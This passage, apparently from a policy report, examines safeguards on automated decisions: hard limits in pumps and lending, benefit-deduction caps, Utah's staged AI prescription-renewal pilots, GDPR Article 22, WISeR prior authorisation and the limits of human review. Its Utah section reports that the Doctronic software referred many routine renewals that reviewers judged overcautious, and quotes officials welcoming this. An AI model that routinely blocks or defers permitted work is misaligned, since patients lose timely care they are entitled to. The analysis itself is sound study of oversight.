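A 2018 systematic review led by Emily Powers concluded that hard stops can be effective, but that hospitals should use them sparingly and keep adjusting them based on user feedback. It also urged researchers to report unintended consequences. Strom's group learned of the delays because someone was watching for them, which is less likely when a hospital simply turns on a new stop.

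### Dose limits in infusion pumps

A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Many pumps contain a drug library, which lists for each drug a soft limit that the nurse can override and a hard limit that the nurse cannot. If the nurse types 70 instead of 7, the pump can block the infusion. On pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief, pressing the button has no effect for a set number of minutes after each dose.

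The limits apply only if the nurse selects the drug from the library. Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues studied 744 admissions for heart surgery in 2005, comparing periods when the pumps' safety software was on with periods when it was off. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 days of pump use with the software on and 2.03 with it off, so the software did not measurably reduce them. Nurses had bypassed the library for about a quarter of infusions. The pumps of the time made this easy, and a hard limit does little good if bypassing it is the quickest way to start work.

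An ordinary infusion pump has sensors for air and pressure in the tube but none for the patient's condition. If it detects air or a blockage, or if one of these sensors fails, it normally stops and sounds an alarm. Stopping is sensible for most drugs, but it can cause an emergency for some patients in intensive care who depend on a drug such as noradrenaline to maintain their blood pressure, because the body clears the drug within minutes. Their safety then depends on a nurse arriving quickly.

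### Insulin pumps without a sensor reading

An automated insulin pump receives a glucose reading about every five minutes and adjusts the dose, up to a maximum amount. A trial published in 2013 tested a safeguard that suspended insulin if glucose fell too low and the wearer did not respond to an alarm. The safeguard could suspend insulin for no more than two hours. Among 247 people with type 1 diabetes, it reduced low glucose at night by about 38 percent, on a measure that combined depth and duration. Long-term glucose control did not get worse, and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

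Insulin pumps also need a rule for when glucose readings stop. After 20 minutes without a reading, the Omnipod 5 delivers insulin at the wearer's preset background rate or the software's recent rate, whichever is lower. Tandem's Control-IQ goes back to the preset rate. Neither can respond to falling glucose until readings resume, so the wearer has to test their blood.

A wrong reading is harder to deal with than a missing one. If someone sleeps on their sensor, the pressure can produce a falsely low reading, and the pump may suspend insulin that the person needs. If the reading is falsely high, the pump may give too much. The maximum dose cannot prevent this mistake, but it limits how much extra insulin the pump gives.

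Benefit software that takes earnings from another organisation's records may receive no figures or wrong ones. If no figures arrive, it could keep paying the last amount an official verified. If the figures are wrong, only a cap on how much a payment can change in one month would limit the harm. Such a cap would be new for most agencies, and it would sometimes delay a correct reduction.

### Limits on lending

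In Florida, a lender must check a state database before making a payday loan, which is a small, expensive loan that the borrower repays from their next wages. If the database shows that the applicant already has such a loan or repaid one within the past 24 hours, the lender may not lend. All licensed lenders use the same database, so the applicant cannot get round the rule by going to another shop.

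The 24-hour gap is a cooling-off period, meant to stop people from repaying one loan with the next. In 2014, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that borrowers in states with such a period were less likely to take out a new loan on the same day, but the share who took one out within 14 days was almost the same as elsewhere. Many borrowers evidently waited a day and borrowed again, so the limit changed very little even though lenders complied with it.

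Digital lending rules that the Reserve Bank of India issued in 2022 and revised in 2025 give borrowers a cooling-off period after they take out a loan. During this period, a borrower can leave the loan without a penalty by repaying the principal and the cost of credit so far. The lender's board sets the length, but the 2022 rules required at least three days for loans of a week or longer, and the 2025 version reduced the minimum to one day. The period helps someone who accepted a loan too quickly, but not someone who has already spent the money on a hospital bill. The rules also set a hard limit on automation, since a lender's software may not raise a borrower's credit limit unless the borrower asks.

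Affordability limits block loans that are too large for the borrower's income. They inevitably block some people who could repay, such as a trainee surgeon whose salary is about to double. The UK allows for such cases by limiting loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15 percent of new mortgages, a rule in place since 2014. The Bank of England has since let individual lenders go above 15 percent as long as the total across all lenders does not. Lenders can therefore approve exceptions but have to choose them carefully, because each one uses up part of the allowance.

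These rules protect people only from loans they should not have. A hard limit could also protect applicants from wrongful refusals. For example, a regulator could forbid software to refuse anyone whose credit file appears to mix two people's records, and require a loan officer to sort out the file. This suggested limit would catch only the kinds of mistake that someone had thought to list.

### Caps on recovering benefit debts

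Welfare agencies often recover debts by deducting them from later payments. In April 2025 the UK lowered the cap on most deductions from Universal Credit from 25 to 15 percent of the standard allowance, the basic monthly amount. For a claimant with a £400 allowance, this reduces the maximum monthly deduction from £100 to £60. If the agency wrongly claims a debt of £1,200 and the claimant needs six months to get it cancelled, the agency will have taken up to £360 by then instead of £600.

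The cap reduces the harm a false debt does, but it doesn't make false debts less likely. It also gives claimants with real debts longer to repay. Taxpayers mainly wait longer for the money, but they also lose the debts that the agency never recovers.

An agency that sets its own cap can also remove it. In March 2024 the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, stopped withholding people's entire payments to recover a debt and set a default maximum of 10 percent. A year later, under a new government, it announced a return to 100 percent, then settled on 50 percent within weeks. A person receiving $1,500 a month could have lost $150 or $750 a month for the same debt, depending on the year. A cap in legislation would be harder to change, although a legislature that needed savings might still change it.

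### Caps on the number of adverse decisions

A limit on how many adverse decisions a system may issue in a day is so far mostly an idea. The nearest example comes from Medicaid. Before states resumed eligibility checks in 2023, the federal government advised them to start no more than a ninth of their renewals in any month, partly so that overloaded staff would not remove eligible people. This advice was not binding, and it limited how many renewals states started, not how many people they refused.

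Suppose an agency normally stops 400 payments a day and allows its software to stop at most 600. A faulty update then makes the software propose stopping 2,000 a day. The software stops the first 600, and the other 1,400 people keep their payments while their cases wait for staff. The limit applies even if auditors have not yet confirmed an error. If the agency takes five working days to find the fault, it will have stopped 3,000 payments instead of 10,000. It may well find the fault sooner, because someone has to explain why the queue has grown.

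The cap would have done little about Robodebt. The Australian government introduced the scheme to raise far more debts, so it would presumably have set the cap high enough to allow them. A cap also would not stop software from making wrong decisions at its usual rate. A better limit for Robodebt would have prevented the software from creating a debt for any fortnight without a payslip or bank record covering it. This would have blocked every debt based on averaging alone, however much the department hoped to save.

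### Staged release in Utah

Another kind of limit restricts how much a system may do on its own until it has a track record. Utah is trying this with an AI system that the company Doctronic launched in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. State law reserves this task for licensed professionals, but a state office can waive such laws for supervised trials. The trial's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025.

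The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and test results. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not change a dose, start a new drug, or renew a controlled substance or anything outside a fixed list. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for one. A patient who reaches one of these limits is usually referred to a person, but a patient whose name or label the software cannot match receives only an email address for technical support.

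The list is a rather coarse limit, because whether a renewal is low-risk depends on the patient as well as the drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191 drugs on it. They include vitamins and antihistamines but also apixaban, which prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that is dangerous for people with certain heart conditions. Much of the protection therefore comes from the software's questions. The state later removed one drug from the list, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

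Utah has since approved two similar pilots. One company, Legion, renews prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported in October that another, Nolla, may issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctors check fewer cases as each pilot progresses.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors each |
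| Doctors check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10 percent a month | Random sample each month | 10 percent a month, plus escalations and side effects |
| Needed to advance | Agreement sets no figure | Over 98 percent agreement with doctors, then over 99 percent | 95 percent agreement, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

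Accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) relayed a report that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be much stricter than checking 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10 percent of cases, which is weaker than the signed terms require.

### The Utah results

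In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations and wanted more information in the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. The software passed the other 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state office calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

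The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. The choice between 91 and 97 percent also matters because only the higher figure would meet Nolla's terms, and neither would meet Legion's. The second doctor saw only the disagreements, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer method would also send the second doctor some cases in which the first had agreed with the software. Requiring perfect agreement would be unreasonable, though, because doctors also disagree with each other. According to the state's slides, they agreed with the software about as often as with one another.

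A system that makes no dangerous mistakes in 250 cases could still make them later. If it makes such a mistake with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 250 cases, this chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 1.2 percent, so a flawless first stage can rule out only error rates higher than that. If all 1,250 cases in the first two stages are flawless, this limit falls to 0.24 percent. At that rate, a system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make about 240 dangerous mistakes.

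The long list of drugs makes the first stage weaker still. If 250 patients each renewed one drug and every drug were equally popular, about 50 of the 191 would never come up. The real number would probably be higher, since some drugs are far more common than others. Doctors could have checked 250 cases without seeing any renewals of flecainide. Lifting full review separately for each type of drug would avoid this, but the rarer types would stay under full review for years.

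The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April, 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal, which was a reasonable answer for the first stage. The American College of Physicians was more concerned about what comes next, and argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe without a doctor's prior approval.

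Doctronic said in July that it expected to move to automatic renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The state had also said, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The gradual approach has limited the risk so far, but it has produced no evidence about unsupervised renewals because none have taken place.

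A company can also change its software between stages. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. The tuned version would approve some patients whom the tested version had sent to a doctor, and the earlier cases provide the least evidence about these patients. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that companies may make significant changes after approval with less scrutiny. A strict scheme would send the system back a stage after a serious error or any change that lets it approve more people. Utah can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but the agreement has no provision for automatically sending the system back a stage.

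Staged release would suit benefit decisions fairly well, because an official can check a claim against payslips within days. In lending, it would mostly show whether the software agrees with loan officers, because few lenders would wait at each stage to see which borrowers repay.

### When to block and when to warn

A hard stop does more good than harm when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, where *q* is the share of blocked actions that are wrong, *H* is the harm a wrong action does, and *B* is the harm of blocking a justified one. Almost nobody needs ten times the normal dose of a drug, so *q* is close to 1 and the pump should block that dose. If only a fifth of the blocked actions are wrong, *H* has to be more than four times *B*. In Strom's trial, *H* was a serious bleed, but *B* could be an untreated infection in someone with HIV, so the hard stop was a poor choice even though prescribing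 the two drugs together is nearly always a mistake.

A hard limit also works only if someone can describe the error in advance. No limit on individual scores would have revealed the bias in the American health score that predicted cost, because each score looked normal. Hard limits work better when the error is rare. A pharmacist can deal properly with five blocked orders a week, but with fifty a day they will start approving them unread, and the block will only delay the orders.

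Most limits need a process for granting justified exceptions, and it has to be quick enough to prevent harm from the delay. A mortgage applicant can wait a week for a senior loan officer, but a patient with pneumonia overnight needs an on-call pharmacist, or a doctor with authority to override the limit and explain later. The organisation should count how often people request exceptions and how often staff approve them. If staff approve nine out of ten requests, the limit is probably in the wrong place. If they approve none, some people who needed an exception may have stopped asking.

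## Laws that require a human decision

Staff who grant exceptions to a hard limit see only the cases that the limit has blocked. Many laws require a person to take part in ordinary adverse decisions, or to be available if someone objects. These laws differ mainly in when that person has to act.

| Law | When a person must act |
|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then usually afterwards, on request |
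| UK version of the GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Afterwards, on request |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Afterwards, on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | At no fixed point, but the design must let a person monitor the system and step in |
| California's SB 1120, for health insurers | Before a refusal on medical grounds |
| US merit staffing rules, for benefits | Before a decision on eligibility, including an approval |

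The timing of human review largely determines how many people get it. In the earlier example, an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions a month, 2,000 of them wrong. If a person must review each case before the agency refuses it, the agency carries out 10,000 reviews, which include all 2,000 wrong decisions. If people have to ask for a review afterwards and 2 percent do, the agency carries out only 200, which include about 40 of the wrong decisions.

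### The EU ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The article describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU's highest court treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

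The ban on fully automated decisions has three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

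A lender that can show its contracts require instant decisions may therefore use software to refuse applicants and offer them human review afterwards. For that lender, the ban works much like the right to human intervention that replaced it in the UK, except that the lender must first justify the automation.

An organisation also can't escape the ban by having someone approve whatever the software produces. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require that person's involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

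### Credit scores as decisions

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

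If that were right, she could not have got the details from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases.

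A bank therefore cannot fix the problem by having a clerk sign the refusal, because the scoring company has already made the automated decision. That company needs one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, since the law regulated how lenders used scores and not how companies produced them.

The ruling does not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers clearly relies strongly on the score, and one that lends to half of them after reading their bank statements probably does not. The same score could therefore count as a decision when one lender uses it but only as information when another does. Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can count as a decision at all, and noted that the court had relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. A scoring company with different customers could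 dispute that account in a later case.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that the ruling covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Drivers could not work while their accounts were blocked, much as welfare claimants may be unable to pay the rent when their payments are suspended.

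Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it gives little indication of the total number affected.

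Uber said it would appeal, and the fine may well shrink. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 has been annulled by courts or is still being contested by companies. The finding on temporary suspensions matters more for welfare and credit than the size of the fine, because an agency that automatically stops a payment "pending investigation" may already have made a decision that Article 22 forbids.

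### Intervention after the decision

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still face tighter restrictions, which affects disability benefits.

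Under these rules, a refusal can take effect before a person has reviewed it. Someone refused a mortgage may lose little by asking for a human review a week later, but someone who needs money for food may not be able to wait.

The EU has created a broader right to human intervention for consumer credit. Under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and does not cover mortgages, an applicant can ask for a person to intervene whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. The assessment does not have to be solely automated, so the right also covers someone whom a loan officer turned down after looking at a score. The applicant can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

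### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

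None of this requires anyone to examine a particular case. A benefit agency could comply by having one trained team watch a dashboard, with the power to override any result, even if nobody read most refusals before they went out. The team might notice a sudden jump in refusals sooner than fifty caseworkers who each see only their own files, but it would probably miss a single claimant whose records the agency had confused with someone else's. Article 14 is therefore useful alongside Article 22 but would be a poor replacement for it.

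### Refusals that only a clinician may make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that a treatment is unnecessary. That person must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Software may still approve requests, so easy cases are decided quickly.

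Later state laws differ in how much they let software decide. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds, though a quick human signature might be enough to comply. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", though insurers can use them for administrative support and fraud detection. Read literally, the Texas law could bar even a program that only recommends a refusal.

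These laws have two large gaps. They mostly cover decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer may not need a clinician to refuse a treatment that the plan excludes. States also generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, rarely required approval in advance until January 2026. Under its WISeR pilot, doctors in six states are now expected to request approval for 41 types of service that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. If a doctor doesn't request approval, the claim goes through review before Medicare pays it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) invited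 technology companies to carry out the reviews in return for a share of the spending they prevent.

Under the WISeR model, software may not refuse a request by itself, and a qualified clinician working for the contractor must review every denial. Katten's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model* adds that doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A refusal therefore can't be appealed if the patient goes without the treatment.

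This weakens the main financial check on the contractors, who lose their payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that poor quality scores cut a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A contractor that refused 20 percent more requests, all for services of similar cost, and received the maximum cut would still earn 8 percent more than before (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), as long as few of the extra refusals were overturned on appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a contractor that is often wrong, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the payment cut.

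Early figures from Texas suggest that clinicians did change many results. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* relays a Washington Post report that contractors there approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a physician's review. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that initially failed, so the first stage delayed a lot of care that met the rules. The figures come from one state over a short period.

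EFF's records show that two of the other contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Contractors were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Innovaccer, in Ohio, warned before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. This was a sensible, safe fallback for patients, although Ohio doctors still reported waits of weeks.

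The latest results, published in October, compare the six pilot states with states outside the pilot. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected in the first half of the year, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so the new requirement is the likely cause. The data also included patients who were not on Medicare, so use may have fallen more among those the pilot covered.

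Nobody yet knows whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The fall was steepest in the first three months, when the backlogs were bad, so some patients may have had their injections later. Some doctors may also have stopped submitting requests, and the review requirement offers no protection in those cases because there is no request for a clinician to review.

### Merit staffing in US benefits

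American law has required people to decide benefit claims since long before AI. In the 1930s some states gave jobs in their new unemployment insurance offices to political supporters, and payments arrived weeks late. Congress responded in 1939 by requiring states to hire on merit. These merit staffing rules now help determine which tasks a state may give to a contractor or a computer.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that federal agencies have given states contradictory guidance on automation. A January 2021 letter from the Labor Department allows only merit staff to analyse facts to decide eligibility, make the decision or advise claimants about eligibility. It also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment. Read strictly, it rules out even software that analyses a case for an official. But the department's handbook, last revised in 2012, accepts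 that some states issue certain decisions "without adjudicator intervention", provided the facts lead to only one conclusion.

The rules for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, are also unclear. The regulation allows only merit staff to interview applicants and certify them. A study for the agency in charge interpreted this to mean that a worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation does not use those words. Software may "stage the case" by gathering and arranging information. The agency's 2024 guidance on advanced automation then included little about merit staffing and instead emphasised a duty to report major changes.

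Letting the 2021 letter override the older handbook would resolve the conflict between the two documents for unemployment insurance. But states that automate simple approvals would then be breaking the rules, and states that don't would risk missing federal deadlines. Ho and colleagues found that many states facing this choice during the pandemic put the deadlines first and experimented with AI.

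### What meaningful involvement requires

Most of these laws depend on whether a person really takes part in the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, notes that in the UK human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and can also be a legal duty in itself. Organisations have a reason to describe minimal involvement as meaningful, because this takes them outside the strictest rules. When they assess whether involvement is meaningful, UK law requires them to consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the result. Ministers can make regulations that define what counts as meaningful.

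A workable test has four parts, and failing any of them is enough to make the review a formality.

The reviewer must have the authority to override the system without asking the manager whose targets an override would disrupt. Under the Dutch regulator's draft guidance, reviewers should likewise have real authority to overrule the system. Colleen Taylor, who warned her managers about Robodebt, understood the problem well but had no power to stop the scheme.

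The reviewer needs the evidence as well as the output. Someone who sees only an annual income divided by 26 can't tell whether the claimant earned it all before claiming benefits. Similarly, a loan officer who sees a SCHUFA score without the reasons for it has little basis for questioning it.

A doctor who needs 15 minutes to read a file can review about 30 in a working day. If the insurer assigns 300 a day, the doctor has about a minute and a half for each and will have to trust the automated recommendation in most cases.

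**Competence.** The reviewer must know enough to recognise an error, so California requires a reviewer competent in the particular clinical issue. A welfare reviewer must know the law as well as the software. An official who believed income averaging was lawful could have spent an hour on a Robodebt file and still confirmed the debt.

A regulator can check some of this from records of caseloads and overrides. If 5 percent of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, they should change about five of every 200 refusals. The chance that they would change none of the 200 is below 1 percent, so a long run without changes means either that the system is unusually accurate or that the reviewers are catching very little. The check is crude, because reviewers could also change the wrong cases. Judging how well they perform requires separate evidence.

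### When a system advises and an official signs

If a person's involvement is just enough to count as meaningful, the UK safeguards for solely automated decisions, including notice and a right to human intervention, do not apply, even if software shaped the outcome. For example, if officials' involvement in the Universal Credit test is meaningful, a claimant who loses money after the model selects their claim has no right under these articles to learn what the model contributed. SCHUFA is of little help to the claimant because it was decided after Brexit and does not bind British courts.

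Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule can fill the gap. In a case from the 1970s, the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He believed the council could not select grammar school pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock concluded that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

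Huq's argument, applied to AI, is that an authority relying heavily on a system's recommendation should inquire into the system as well as the case. The more the authority relies on the output, the more it should find out about whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. For example, a department that acts on fraud flags might have to know how often they are wrong for people with irregular earnings. It could establish this once and tell every caseworker, so the duty need not be expensive.

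But courts enforce this duty lightly, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq discusses, wonders whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that the standard need not change, because when an authority relies on a system, the system's reliability may become so important that ignoring it is irrational.

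That is persuasive for a department that never tested its model, but less so for one that commissioned a weak test, because a court would be reluctant to judge the statistics. A claimant would also have to discover that AI was involved and then pay for a court case, and the duty does not bind private lenders or insurers. Huq's reading needs no new legislation, but it would close only part of the gap.

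### The case against requiring a person

The simplest objection to these laws is cost. If each of 10,000 refusals a month takes 20 minutes to review, the agency needs about 25 full-time reviewers. At £15 a review, that costs £150,000 a month. If 10 percent of the refusals are wrong and reviewers catch a third of those, each correction costs about £450. That is worth paying to prevent an eviction, but not to restore £20 that the person could have recovered by phone. If reviewers catch only one error in twenty, each correction costs £3,000.

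The delay caused by requiring a human decision can do more damage than the expense. During the pandemic, claims at state unemployment agencies rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. Ho and colleagues describe one state that thought it needed at least three times its usual staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants nationally waited over a month for their benefits. For many of them, a fast decision with some risk of error would have been better than an accurate one in six weeks.

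People also make many mistakes. In 2023, nearly half of SNAP refusals were improper or lacked adequate notice, although the programme reserves certification for merit staff. Ho and colleagues conclude that the law should require agencies to evaluate their systems and compare the errors made by people, by software and by the two together. An agency could then use people only where they reduce errors.

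Evaluating automated systems is a good idea, but it is a weak substitute for requiring a human decision where nobody wants to know the results. Checking a few dozen of MiDAS's accusations by hand would have exposed its errors, but Michigan kept the system running for two years. Requiring a person to confirm each accusation would at least have put the evidence in front of someone. An average error rate is also a poor guide to how a system will treat a claimant whose circumstances its designers never considered.

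Much of the delay comes from requiring a person to decide approvals as well as denials. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 applications clearly meet the rules. If software may approve those and staff decide only the other 2,000, most applicants get their money at once and the queue for everyone else is a fifth as long. California allows automatic approval for medical care, while the SNAP rules generally do not allow it for food benefits. Software will wrongly approve some applications, and unless the law limits recovery, the agency may later demand the money back from people who have already spent it.

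## How well human reviewers catch wrong decisions

Laws that require a human decision assume that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Reviewers miss some of them, and they also change some decisions that were right. Suppose a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong outputs but spoil a share *f* of the right ones. The share still wrong after review is:

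*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

With *e* at 10 percent, *c* at 40 percent and *f* at 5 percent, the error rate after review is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 percent, slightly higher than the 10 percent without review. If the outputs were 10,000 refusals, reviewers would overturn 400 wrongful refusals and 450 correct ones. An agency might accept this higher error rate if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than an undue payment.

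Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the chance that a reviewer changes a wrong output, and *f* is the chance that a reviewer changes a right one. This condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. When 10 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, and when 1 percent are wrong, more than 99 times as likely. Michigan's MiDAS was wrong so often that almost anyone who read the files would have improved the results.

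### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight described, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they cannot.

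Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, they follow a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a good system after seeing it make a mistake. In the formula, automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

Green reports that police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, while American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. Several studies found that the judges were harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

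Green also argues that requiring an officer to check each facial recognition match made it easier to adopt such a system and gave others someone to blame when it failed. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, even though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

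Green proposes requiring an agency to prove that human oversight works before relying on it. The agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would then test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could use the algorithm in this way only if the tests showed that people could oversee it and that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would monitor overrides after the launch. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly advised against relying on human oversight that fails such tests.

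This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run a test that a claimant cannot. The proposal is weaker when the evidence is missing, because Green's default is then usually for people to decide alone, and nobody has to prove that they do it well. Staff make mistakes too, as the many improper SNAP refusals show, so a fair test would include the old process as well as the new one.

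### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records. Cases above a certain risk carry a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them.

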